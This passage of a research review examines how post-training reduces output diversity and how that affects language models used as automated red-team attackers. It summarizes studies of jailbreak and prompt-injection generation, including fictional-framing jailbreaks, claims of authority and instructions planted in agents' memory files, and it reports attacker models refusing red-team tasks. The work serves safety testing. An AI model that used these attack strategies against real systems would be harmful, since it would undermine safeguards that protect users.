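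Their results by task mostly support this, but summarization is an exception. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, removing the reasoning raised the final Think model's embedding distance from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, with a judge model preferring them to reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%. Much of the regained variety may therefore come from bad summaries, but "no recovery" is too strong.

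### Varied words, similar meanings

The final Think model's wording was more varied than the base model's on 10 of the 15 tasks, as measured by EAD, which is based on distinct runs of words. In story writing, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective types to 2.6. Sixteen stories could thus differ in nearly every sentence and still have similar subjects and plots.

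Part of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each story. A base model that gets stuck repeating a sentence scores lower, even if its 16 stories have nothing in common. The fall in embedding distance is better evidence of reduced diversity, though a base model that wanders off the subject would increase the distances between its stories. Either way, a red team that checked only for repeated wording could miss the loss of diversity.

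Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to measure whether sentences in two outputs agree with or contradict each other. On PRISM, a dataset that includes conversations about contested topics, Think's answers had converged in embedding distance but still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, while Instruct's answers did not contradict each other more than they agreed. The contradictions could mean that Think still gives several points of view or that it is inconsistent, and the measure does not distinguish between the two.

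### Can instructions bring back the missing answers?

A narrow default would matter less if users could ask for something else. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by deliberately narrowing models. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. They fine-tuned models toward one end, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics left out of the training.

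With supervised fine-tuning, all three models tested (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. They also became harder to steer, increasingly giving the trained answer even when explicitly told to answer from the opposite point of view. The same happened with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and with reinforcement learning from human feedback on Llama 3.1. A weaker KL penalty made the effect worse, as the formula for the optimum suggests.

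Dierking and colleagues then tested two explanations for why a model fails to express a requested view, which are easy to confuse when the model is used as an attacker. The model may be able to identify the answer that fits the view but refuse to give it, or it may no longer be able to identify that answer. The researchers showed the models both answers and asked which one expressed a given view. In most cases where a model had failed to follow the instruction, it also failed this question, and refusals accounted for only a small share of the failures. Further training on these recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability, while the models' default answers mostly stayed the same.

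The training data here was deliberately far more one-sided than the mix used for a commercial assistant, so the effect in such an assistant could be a different size. More encouragingly, some models could still argue for the opposing answer in their own words after they had stopped picking it from two options, although further training weakened that ability too. An attacker model that never uses role play unprompted may likewise still be able to write it on request, which a developer can easily test by asking.

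### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

Some of the lost variety was never worth having. If a base model gives eight different wrong answers to a sum and an assistant gives none, the assistant's outputs are less diverse and better. The two embedding distances that Karouzos and colleagues compute, D_a over all 16 outputs and D_c over only the correct ones, show how much of the drop this explains. The share that remains among correct outputs is

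(D_c(base) − D_c(post)) / (D_a(base) − D_a(post))

A share near 100% means that the correct answers became more alike, while a share near zero means that post-training mainly removed errors. The table applies the formula to the averages Karouzos and colleagues give for the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable formatting instructions, and MBPP and HumanEval are sets of programming problems.

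| Task | All outputs, base → Instruct | Correct outputs, base → Instruct | Share of drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues give 83% for IFEval, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The two sets of figures broadly agree for IFEval and HumanEval. For MBPP, Think's averages give 65%, so the two sets disagree about whether most of the narrowing was real or came from the removal of errors. The 38% should therefore be treated with caution.

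The method probably understates the narrowing. It needs at least two correct outputs per problem, so the base model's figure comes only from problems it solved at least twice in 16 tries. Those are likely to be easier problems with an obvious solution, where even a varied model gives similar answers. The assistants' figures also include harder problems. This matters most on HumanEval, where the base model rarely succeeded.

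Variety among correct answers is useful even when one answer is enough. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, because its mistakes differed from one attempt to the next. It raised Think's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered each assistant's accuracy or left it about the same. If a model's most common answer is a misconception, sampling 16 answers only makes that answer look more certain.

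### More variety or more usable outputs?

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They argue that variety is useful only among outputs that meet a quality threshold, and post-trained models score higher than base models on their combined measure of diversity and quality.

One study adapted 108 programming problems into open-ended tasks. Each task described the input a program would receive and left the model to decide what the program should do with it. Models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, wrote 32 programs per task. A program passed if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as different if they gave different results on at least one input, however similar their code looked. This measure compares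 what the programs do, so it avoids the weaknesses of embeddings.

Ordinary embedding distance fell after post-training, as in the Olmo 3 study. But the combined score rose, and it was much higher after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. DPO showed no clear advantage over supervised fine-tuning in programming. In a second test, a judge model rated quality and similarity on 100 story prompts. The combined score again rose after post-training, and so did the variety of wording, which matches the Olmo 3 study's result for stories.

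Shypula and colleagues then looked only at programs that passed. Among these, preference-tuned models (those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning) produced more repetitive programs than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The preference-tuned models still had a higher combined score because many more of their programs passed. Karouzos and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that preference-tuned models keep more diversity among high-quality outputs, but the paper found that they keep less among passing programs.

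An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which six work and all six do different things. A post-trained model also writes 32, of which 29 work, but they do only 12 different things. The post-trained model has produced twice as many distinct working programs, but two of its working programs chosen at random are more likely to do the same thing than two of the base model's. Shypula and colleagues' combined score is meant to reward the number of distinct working programs in a set, while embedding distance among correct outputs captures how different two working programs tend to be.

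However, the formula for comparing pairs of programs, as printed, does not quite measure yield. It gives 0 to a pair if both programs fail or both do the same thing, and 1 to every other pair, including a working program and a broken one. A model that wrote one working program 16 times and broken code 16 times would score 256/496, or 0.52, the same as a model that wrote 32 working programs split evenly between two behaviors. A model with only three working programs out of 32 could score at most 0.18. Raising the number of working programs from three to 16 would therefore nearly triple the score even if all 16 did the same thing. This weakens the comparison with base models, many of whose programs failed. The story test multiplied the two quality ratings instead, which gives no credit for pairing a good story with a bad one, and its results were in the same direction.

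Yield also depends on the number of attempts. The Olmo 3 results show how far a less reliable but more varied base model can catch up when given more attempts. The table compares the share of problems solved on one attempt with the share solved at least once in 16.

| Task | Base, 1 attempt | Instruct, 1 attempt | Base, 16 attempts | Instruct, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
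| MBPP | 24% | 38% | 54% | 53% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% | 8% | 29% | 20% |
| HumanEval | 2% | 81% | 14% | 98% |

On GSM8K and MBPP, Instruct's lead over the base model disappeared with 16 attempts. On HumanEval, the base model was so unreliable that its variety hardly helped. Which of these cases a red team's task resembles depends on how often a base model can write a usable attack.

### Convergence between models

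Adding a second model from another developer does less to broaden a narrow generator's output if the two models give similar responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models and reports on 25 in detail. Each model responded 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity between different models averaged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto.

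In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the responses in two dimensions and saw two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed responses from 43 of the models. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so responses to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11, are too low a baseline for judging whether a similarity of 0.8 is high. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above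 0.8, even under a sampling method intended to increase variety. Some convergence remains after the correction, though much less than the comparison with unrelated responses suggested.

The check did not confirm the two groups. A language model labeled each metaphor by what it compared time to, and a river appeared in 90% of the responses. A weaver appeared in only 3% and was one of dozens of rare comparisons. The set is still very narrow, but it is unknown whether people would write a more varied one, because rivers are among the oldest human images of time and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

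*Artificial Hivemind* does not show that post-training caused the convergence, because it did not compare base models with their own post-trained descendants. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is pretraining data, alignment or something else. If it is shared pretraining data, switching to a base model would not remove the convergence. The Olmo 3 study provides stronger evidence on this point, at least for one family of models, because it compares answers to the same prompts before and after post-training.

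### When an odd output is the useful one

Separating errors from correct answers is straightforward in mathematics, where a wrong answer has no use, but in test generation a flawed output can still be useful. An attack can be clumsy, ungrammatical or barely on topic and still make the target fail, because the judge scores the target's reply rather than the attack. Similarly, someone testing a compiler may want the malformed programs that HumanEval counts as errors. If post-training teaches a model to avoid strange outputs, it could remove useful tests, and the 90% of HumanEval's lost variety that came from errors would be a real loss.

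This does not make every odd output valuable. Most gibberish will do nothing to the target, and it takes as much compute to run as a good attack. The sensible test of an attack is whether it works, which a team can check automatically by running it. Research hypotheses have no such easy check. A reader or a judge model has to decide which ones look promising, and may reject an idea for the unfamiliarity that makes it interesting.

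None of these studies asked models to write attacks or research hypotheses. The closest tasks were writing stories, writing open-ended programs and brainstorming, which an assistant has no reason to refuse. The two studies that compared base models with their post-trained versions used open models, with 7 billion parameters in the Olmo 3 study and at most 70 billion in the other. The largest commercial assistants may behave differently.

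The samples were also small. Average distances over sets of 16 outputs describe a model's common outputs fairly well, but they would barely change if post-training had eliminated the rare ones.

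## Measurements of attacks and test cases written by models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues had Gopher, a base model, write questions for a chatbot. They measured how often the chatbot's replies were offensive and how varied the questions were. Gopher had no assistant training or learned refusals that could have narrowed its output.

### Four ways to get attacks from a base model

The simplest method, zero-shot generation, had Gopher continue the opening of a list of questions. Half a million of these questions drew 18,444 offensive replies. The few-shot method added five earlier questions to the prompt as examples, each chosen with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's estimate of the chance that the reply was offensive. At T = 0.1, a question with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.1. Perez and colleagues also fine-tuned the model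 on questions that had drawn offensive replies. They then trained the fine-tuned version with reinforcement learning, using KL penalties of three strengths.

The table gives their results, with two rows for a smaller version of Gopher. Lower self-BLEU means more varied wording.

| Attacker and method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280B, zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
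| 280B, few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| 280B, supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| 280B, reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| 280B, reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| 280B, reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| 7B, zero-shot | 4.3% | 32.5 | 79.3% |
| 7B, few-shot, T = 0.001 | 13.4% | 33.7 | 79.1% |
| Human-written | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

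For the larger model, the questions became less varied whenever the success rate rose. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% contained the same word because the attacker kept reusing one hypothetical premise.

The reward helps explain why the strength of the penalty mattered so much. It was −ln(1 − r), where r is the judge's score, so it keeps growing as the score approaches 1. In the formula for the optimum of reward training, this reward multiplies a question's probability by (1 − r)^(−1/β), where β is the weight on the penalty divided by the weight on the reward. The ratio of the probability of a question scoring 0.99 to that of one scoring 0.5 therefore rises by a factor of about 350 under the strongest penalty and about 9,200 under the weakest. Perez and colleagues rescaled rewards during training, so these factors don't apply exactly,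 but they show how a modest change in the penalty can have a large effect.

Few-shot prompting tripled the smaller model's success rate but barely changed its self-BLEU, so more success need not mean less varied wording. The method does not change the model's weights and draws new examples for each question, which probably makes it harder for one successful pattern to dominate. However, the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 5% to 36%, a change that self-BLEU does not capture because it compares only wording.

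The human-written questions came from paid adversaries in an earlier project. Reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty produced questions about as successful and varied as theirs, and the smaller model with few-shot prompting did slightly better on both. People and models still seem to have found different failures, since 37 of the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that most often signaled an offensive reply never appeared in the human dataset. The comparison did not measure how many failures people found and the model missed.

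All these measures concern wording. Perez and colleagues also grouped successful zero-shot questions by topic, but they did not compare the number of strategies that each method used. The target, also Gopher, had no safety training, so ordinary questions that worked on it would probably work less often on a current assistant.

### The missing comparison

Measuring how far post-training narrows attacks requires running a base model and its own post-trained descendant as attackers on the same task, with the same target, judge and number of attempts. Perez and colleagues used only base models as attackers. Damianakis and Psounis used a post-trained model to write the attacks for AutoPI, their system for testing agents against prompt injection. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) compared only post-trained attackers, so none of these studies makes the required comparison.

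Combining their results cannot fill the gap, because the targets, judges and tasks also differ. Even within a single study, the comparison would be difficult because a post-trained model can follow a request to write an attack of a certain kind, but a base model works better with the opening of a document to continue. Giving both the same prompt puts one at a disadvantage, while giving them different prompts makes it hard to separate the effects of the prompt and post-training. One solution would be to try both formats on both models and report refusals, successes and strategies separately.

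The Olmo 3 comparison on harmless tasks gives some reason to expect more varied outputs from a base-model attacker, but no estimate of how many would be usable attacks.

### Refusal and the supply of attacks

A post-trained attacker can also fail because it refuses the task. *AutoRed* includes a small experiment on this. The system gives an attacker a short description of a person, such as their profession and interests, and asks for a question the person might pose that could draw a harmful answer. A trained verifier then estimates how many of six small target models would fail on the question. The system keeps questions that score five or six and sends weak ones back for rewriting.

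Diao and colleagues varied the attacker, using a set of 50,000 questions each time. The table shows how many usable prompts each attacker supplied.

| Attacker | Usable prompts | Share of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4,512 | 9.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 1,944 | 3.9% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 0% |

Diao and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B-Instruct failed because of its stronger safety training. This is plausible, since the model is about the same size as the most productive attacker, but they do not give refusal rates. The model could therefore have refused every request, or written questions that were too mild to cause harm or too blunt to get past a target. The verifier is another source of error. In a test by Diao and colleagues, only 68% of the questions it identified as beating at least four of the six targets actually did.

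The number of usable prompts also depends on the instructions used to generate them. In a separate test with 100,000 questions, the persona descriptions raised the number from 26 to 373. A model that writes no usable attacks in one setup may therefore still write some in another.

Small setup choices can affect refusals in other systems too. Damianakis and Psounis used neutral wording in their requests and allowed one retry with a simpler prompt, because their attacker sometimes misclassified the work as malicious activity. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) turned off their attacker's reasoning because it produced refusals. Researchers who compare attackers need to report such settings, or readers may mistake a difference in configuration for a difference between models.

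The AutoRed counts measure how many usable prompts an attacker supplies and are weak evidence of how varied those prompts are. Suppose two attackers each receive 100 requests on each of ten topics. One refuses half the requests on every topic, and the other refuses everything on five topics. Both write 500 prompts, but the first covers ten topics and the second only five. Refusal narrows the range of topics only if it is concentrated on particular topics. Diao and colleagues do not break down the results of the swap by topic or measure diversity separately for each attacker, so the 4,512 prompts from Mistral-7B-Instruct could be more or less varied than the 1,944 from Mistral-Large.

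They do measure diversity for their finished datasets. The harder of the two has a mean embedding distance of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the best of five older methods that modify existing prompts. Much of that variety may come from the personas, which the researchers took from a large existing collection. The prompts also share a general approach of presenting a harmful topic as a legitimate question, often from a professional. Embedding distance can be high even when nearly every prompt does this.

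### Coverage of a fixed list of techniques

Counting the techniques that attacks use avoids this problem, if researchers agree on a list. Damianakis and Psounis tested AutoPI against a published catalogue of techniques and sub-techniques. For each test scenario, AutoPI's attacker writes one injection for every sub-technique, then reworks the failures using feedback from a judge. The attacker stops at the first success.

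The main test of AutoPI used 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. It compared AutoPI with a fixed template and several other attackers, including Climbing the Hill, which trains its attacker with reinforcement learning, and PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies that worked. The test also included a version of AutoPI that skips the catalogue and only reworks the fixed template.

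| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, template only | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| AutoPI, full catalogue | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |

The success rates were measured with each attacker limited to the computing used in AutoPI's full run, while the coverage figures for Climbing the Hill and PIMiner come from longer runs. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full version of AutoPI but used ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar pattern in *ASPIRE*, another red-teaming system. Its search that only refined known attacks succeeded more often than its search that only explored, but found 24 unique vulnerabilities compared with 81.

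The two versions of AutoPI are the most useful comparison because they use the same attacker model. With 529 attempts per scenario, the version that reworks the template broke 67% of scenarios with 20 techniques, and the version that works through the catalogue broke 43% with 31. The search procedure alone therefore made a large difference to coverage. This post-trained model could write working attacks of 31 kinds when asked for each by name, but the result does not show how many kinds it would have produced without the list.

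AutoPI's lead is smaller than the table suggests, because coverage grows with the number of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. Damianakis and Psounis also calculated embedding distances after masking each attack's goal. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as AutoPI's when measured with one encoder and more varied when measured with another. On the scenarios that the fixed template had not broken, AutoPI's attacks were more varied with both encoders. AutoPI's advantage is therefore clearest in its coverage of the technique catalogue, which also guides its search.

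### What a full grid shows

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) arranged attacks in a grid of nine risks, such as stolen credentials, and twelve strategies, giving 108 pairings. The targets were personal assistants that keep memories and instructions in files between sessions. Some attacks were meant to plant malicious instructions in those files, and others started with the instructions already there. The system keeps a count of the pairings covered so far and a summary of recurring patterns, and it directs the attacker to favor neglected pairings and avoid those patterns.

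Within the first 500 successful attacks, the system had covered every risk and every strategy. It had also covered more than 95 of the 108 pairings of risk and strategy for attacks with instructions already in place, and more than 65 for attacks that had to plant them. The pairings are the more informative result, because twelve well-chosen attacks are enough to cover every risk and strategy.

A filled pairing shows that at least one attack with that label worked, which gives a developer an example of that combination to study or train against. It gives little information about variety within the pairing, where 20 attacks might differ only in names and file types.

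The labels also need checking. Damianakis and Psounis label each attack from its finished text, because an attacker asked for one technique may use another or combine several. Their fixed template accounts for five techniques even though it is a single text. Li and colleagues appear to count attacks by the risk and strategy assigned before writing, so some of their attacks may belong under a different risk or strategy.

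An empty cell is even harder to interpret. In AutoPI's main test, 54 sub-techniques never appeared in a successful attack. The target may have resisted them, the attacker may have written them badly, or an earlier success may have ended the search before it reached them. With the same attacker model but Claude Haiku 5.5 as the target, AutoPI's coverage fell from 31 techniques to nine. That test also had only 97 scenarios and stricter labeling, so the target's resistance explains only part of the drop.

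Coverage is also a weaker measure of diversity when the cells are large. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) required their search to cover six broad categories of threat. It found 47 vulnerabilities and covered all six categories, but six successes, one in each category, could have produced the same coverage score. They report that the search needed a separate diversity requirement to stop it from repeating one template.

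A grid supplies the attacker with variety, which is the most important limitation for judging the effect of post-training. Li and colleagues say that a generator without guidance concentrates on a few familiar pairings, but their main results do not include an unguided run that would measure this. A nearly full grid therefore shows what a post-trained attacker can do with a list and a running count, but not how narrow its output would be without them.

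### Instructions set the scope

The person who writes an attacker model's instructions largely decides what it tests for. Perez and colleagues changed the topic of Gopher's questions by rewriting one line of its prompt. When that line asked for questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number. With a general prompt, finding this failure would have depended on how often such questions came up by chance.

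Feffer and colleagues studied instructions more systematically. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single sentence to several hundred words of rules and examples. They then took five sets of real instructions from organizations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and adapted each to three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. One attacker model used these 45 sets to write 22,500 attacks on five targets, and 20,812 of the attacks gave valid results.

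More detailed instructions did not consistently make attacks more successful. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named a broad kind of harm, 16.1% at the middle level of detail, and 17.3% at the most specific level. For physical harm, the success rate fell steadily with detail, from 14.6% to 12.5%. On one heavily guarded target, it dropped from 13.9% to about 5%. The researchers attribute this drop to the target refusing attacks that named a severe harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best.

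Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7%, against 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that did not (15.1% against 18.7%). Feffer and colleagues caution that these two features came with the original templates. With only five templates, another difference between the templates could explain the results.

In their statistical model, changing the kind of harm typically multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, close to the factor of about 1.31 for changing the target. Starting from a success rate of 17%, those factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%. The estimates rest on only three kinds of harm and five targets, so it is less certain that the two effects are similar in size than that both exist.

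Feffer and colleagues conclude that the designers of a red-teaming exercise largely decide which harms it covers. An exercise cannot show that a model is free of harms that nobody asked the attacker to look for. This follows more from the logic of the task than from their data, because the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied they were. For instance, it did not test whether giving attackers examples makes their attacks more alike. An attacker might imitate the examples closely, although Perez and colleagues found that the wording stayed almost as varied when they kept changing the examples.

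The finding also makes it harder to judge how post-training affects diversity. Attacks may all target a single risk because the instructions named only that risk, and a base model given the same instructions could produce an equally narrow set. A fair comparison of attackers needs several sets of instructions, including at least one that does not specify the kind of harm.

### Mathematics problems as a test without refusal

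Writing mathematics problems for schools is a useful parallel to writing attacks because it gives a model no reason to refuse. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared problems from six post-trained models with 1,477 problems from a published curriculum in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*. They removed outputs that were unsolvable, unclear or off topic, so errors could not make either set look more varied.

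The models' problems were much more alike than the human-written ones. Their self-BLEU scores were 73% to 136% higher, and the average similarity of their embeddings was 41% to 112% higher. The tasks they set were also less varied. About 49% of the human problems required a computation, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Fewer than 1% of the models' problems required students to analyze someone's reasoning, and fewer than 1% required them to connect different representations.

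Part of this gap may come from how the two sets were written. Curriculum writers can see which problems they already have and plan the set as a whole. In the basic test, the models wrote each problem separately from the same description of a unit. People who each wrote one problem without seeing the others' work might also have repeated one another.

Tan and colleagues tried two prompts that ask for 20 responses at once, which lets a model plan them as a set. One was verbalized sampling, which asks for a probability with each response, and the other asked for responses reflecting diverse instructional values. For the two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these prompts cut self-BLEU by about a third and embedding similarity by 28%, averaged over mathematics problems and essay feedback.

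Some of the improvement was superficial. Tan and colleagues replaced names, variables and numbers with placeholders, so that two problems differing only in the number of apples would look the same. In mathematics, this removed 25% to 51% of the commercial models' improvement in self-BLEU.

The share of computation problems fell from 81% to 64%, about halfway to the human figure, so the prompts changed more than names and numbers. But problems that asked students to analyze reasoning, connect representations or create something remained nearly as rare as before. Standard diversity scores can miss this gap. When prompted for diverse values, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote problems that, with names and numbers masked, matched the human ones on self-BLEU and were slightly more varied by embedding similarity. The shares of problem types are averages over several models, so Gemini may have done better than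 the others, but its diversity scores alone cannot establish that it covered the rare types.

Tan and colleagues found a similar result when they further trained two smaller assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on the human-written material. Both supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised average diversity scores, yet 96% of the resulting mathematics problems still asked students to compute or construct something. The training also made some outputs worse, and after DPO only 76% of the Llama model's problems were solvable.

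The equivalent for a red team would be attacks that use a larger vocabulary and a wider range of scenarios but rely on the same few strategies. Tan and colleagues did not test a base model, so it is unknown how much of the narrowness in the mathematics problems came from post-training. Computation is also the most common type among the human-written problems, so a model could have learned to favor it during pretraining.

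## Experiments that follow an attacker's diversity during training

Researchers can study when and why an attacker's attacks become less varied by saving the attacker at intervals during training and having each saved version write attacks for the same requests. The final attacks alone do not show this. In most of these experiments, the target is also trained to resist attacks that recently worked. This co-training might keep the attacks varied, because an attack stops earning rewards once the target learns to refuse it.

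### Collapse onto crime fiction

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a co-training method developed at Microsoft. The attacker first trains alone against a fixed target, then the two take turns training, switching every ten steps. The target is also rewarded for helpful answers to harmless requests, so it cannot score well by refusing everything. The judge, GPT-4.1, scores the target's reply for relevance, harm and detail, and the attack for coherence and for keeping to the original request and the instructed strategy. Attacks earn no reward for differing from one another.

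Training made the attackers much more successful. An attacker that started as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct went from 23% to 79% success in breaking GPT-4.1 on held-out requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. However, it came to present almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel, whether the request was about identity theft or fake news.

Refusal does not explain this attacker's weak start, because a version of the same model trained not to refuse succeeded on 22.5% of requests, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary version. Refusal mattered more for Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model that started at 0% and reached 79% after training. Such models often recognized the task as adversarial and censored their own output.

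Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies based on token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The first rewarded the attacker for higher entropy in the first five tokens of an attack, which usually determine its strategy. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), rescales each update to balance the changes that raise entropy against those that lower it. The table compares three attackers after 200 training steps.

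| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made attacks somewhat more varied but lowered the success rate by ten points. The attacker used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as crime novels, but each attack still placed the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. When the researchers raised the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15, the attacker's output became incoherent.

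OPEFO changed almost nothing, perhaps because there was little loss of entropy to correct. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that entropy fell steadily in a run without a remedy, but in this comparison the untreated attacker's entropy ended at 1.02, slightly above the 0.89 at which the OPEFO run began. Even when an attacker's wording varies widely, its attacks may differ only in how a thriller opens.

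The table has no row for the attacker before training, so it cannot show how much variety training removed. The evidence for a collapse is that entropy falls and the sampled attacks are very similar.

Co-training with the 14-billion-parameter attacker cut the target's failure rate from 24% to 2% on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful prompts, but only from 39% to 24% on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the target had practiced against too narrow a range of attacks. This is plausible, but they did not train a second target against a more varied attacker. AdvGame, a rival co-training method, reached 10% on DAN, which shows that a target of this size can do better. But AdvGame also used a different training algorithm, so its advantage may be unrelated to the variety of its attacks.

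### Scoring a group of 16 attacks

AdvGRPO takes its name from GRPO, which scores each output against others in its group. Here, a group consists of several attacks on the same request. The basic calculation gives each attack an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is the attack's reward, r̄ the group's mean reward and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of attacks with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

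Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks on one request and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Eight of the attacks use a fictional framing, and three of those succeed. The other eight use various approaches, and two succeed. The mean reward is 5/16, or 0.31, and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each success has an advantage of +1.48 and each failure has an advantage of −0.67. The average advantage is +0.13 for fictional framing and −0.13 for the other approaches. One extra success is enough to push the attacker toward fictional framing, even though two of the other attacks also worked.

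The calculation ignores whether the successful attacks resemble one another, so five copies of a single attack would each get +1.48, the same as five unrelated attacks. If all 16 attacks succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. A single success among 15 failures gets +3.87, so a lucky attack can have a large influence early in training, when successes are rare.

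### How much diversity remains

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) repeated the co-training experiment with a simpler reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Its prompt named the request but suggested no strategy. The target trained with DPO after every second attacker update.

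Tava introduced a measure called attack diversity retention (ADR). After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests that it had not trained on. For each request b, let d_b be the mean pairwise embedding distance among its attacks. Then

ADR = Σ d_b(after training) / Σ d_b(before training)

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone. The measure compares only attacks on the same request, so variety in the list of requests does not count.

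The table shows three runs with different random seeds. First-attempt success is the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original, untrained target.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 8 attacker updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First-attempt success, before → after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
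| Mean attack length in characters, before → after | 217 → 410 | 222 → 258 | 209 → 431 |
| Hypothetical framing, share of final successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their spread while becoming far more successful. The share of nearly identical attacks rose from at most 5% before training to between 13% and 21% at the end.

Diversity rose before it fell in two of the runs. Run 1 reached an ADR of 1.41 after its first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, while run 2 reached 1.66 after its second. A developer who checked only these early updates would have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied.

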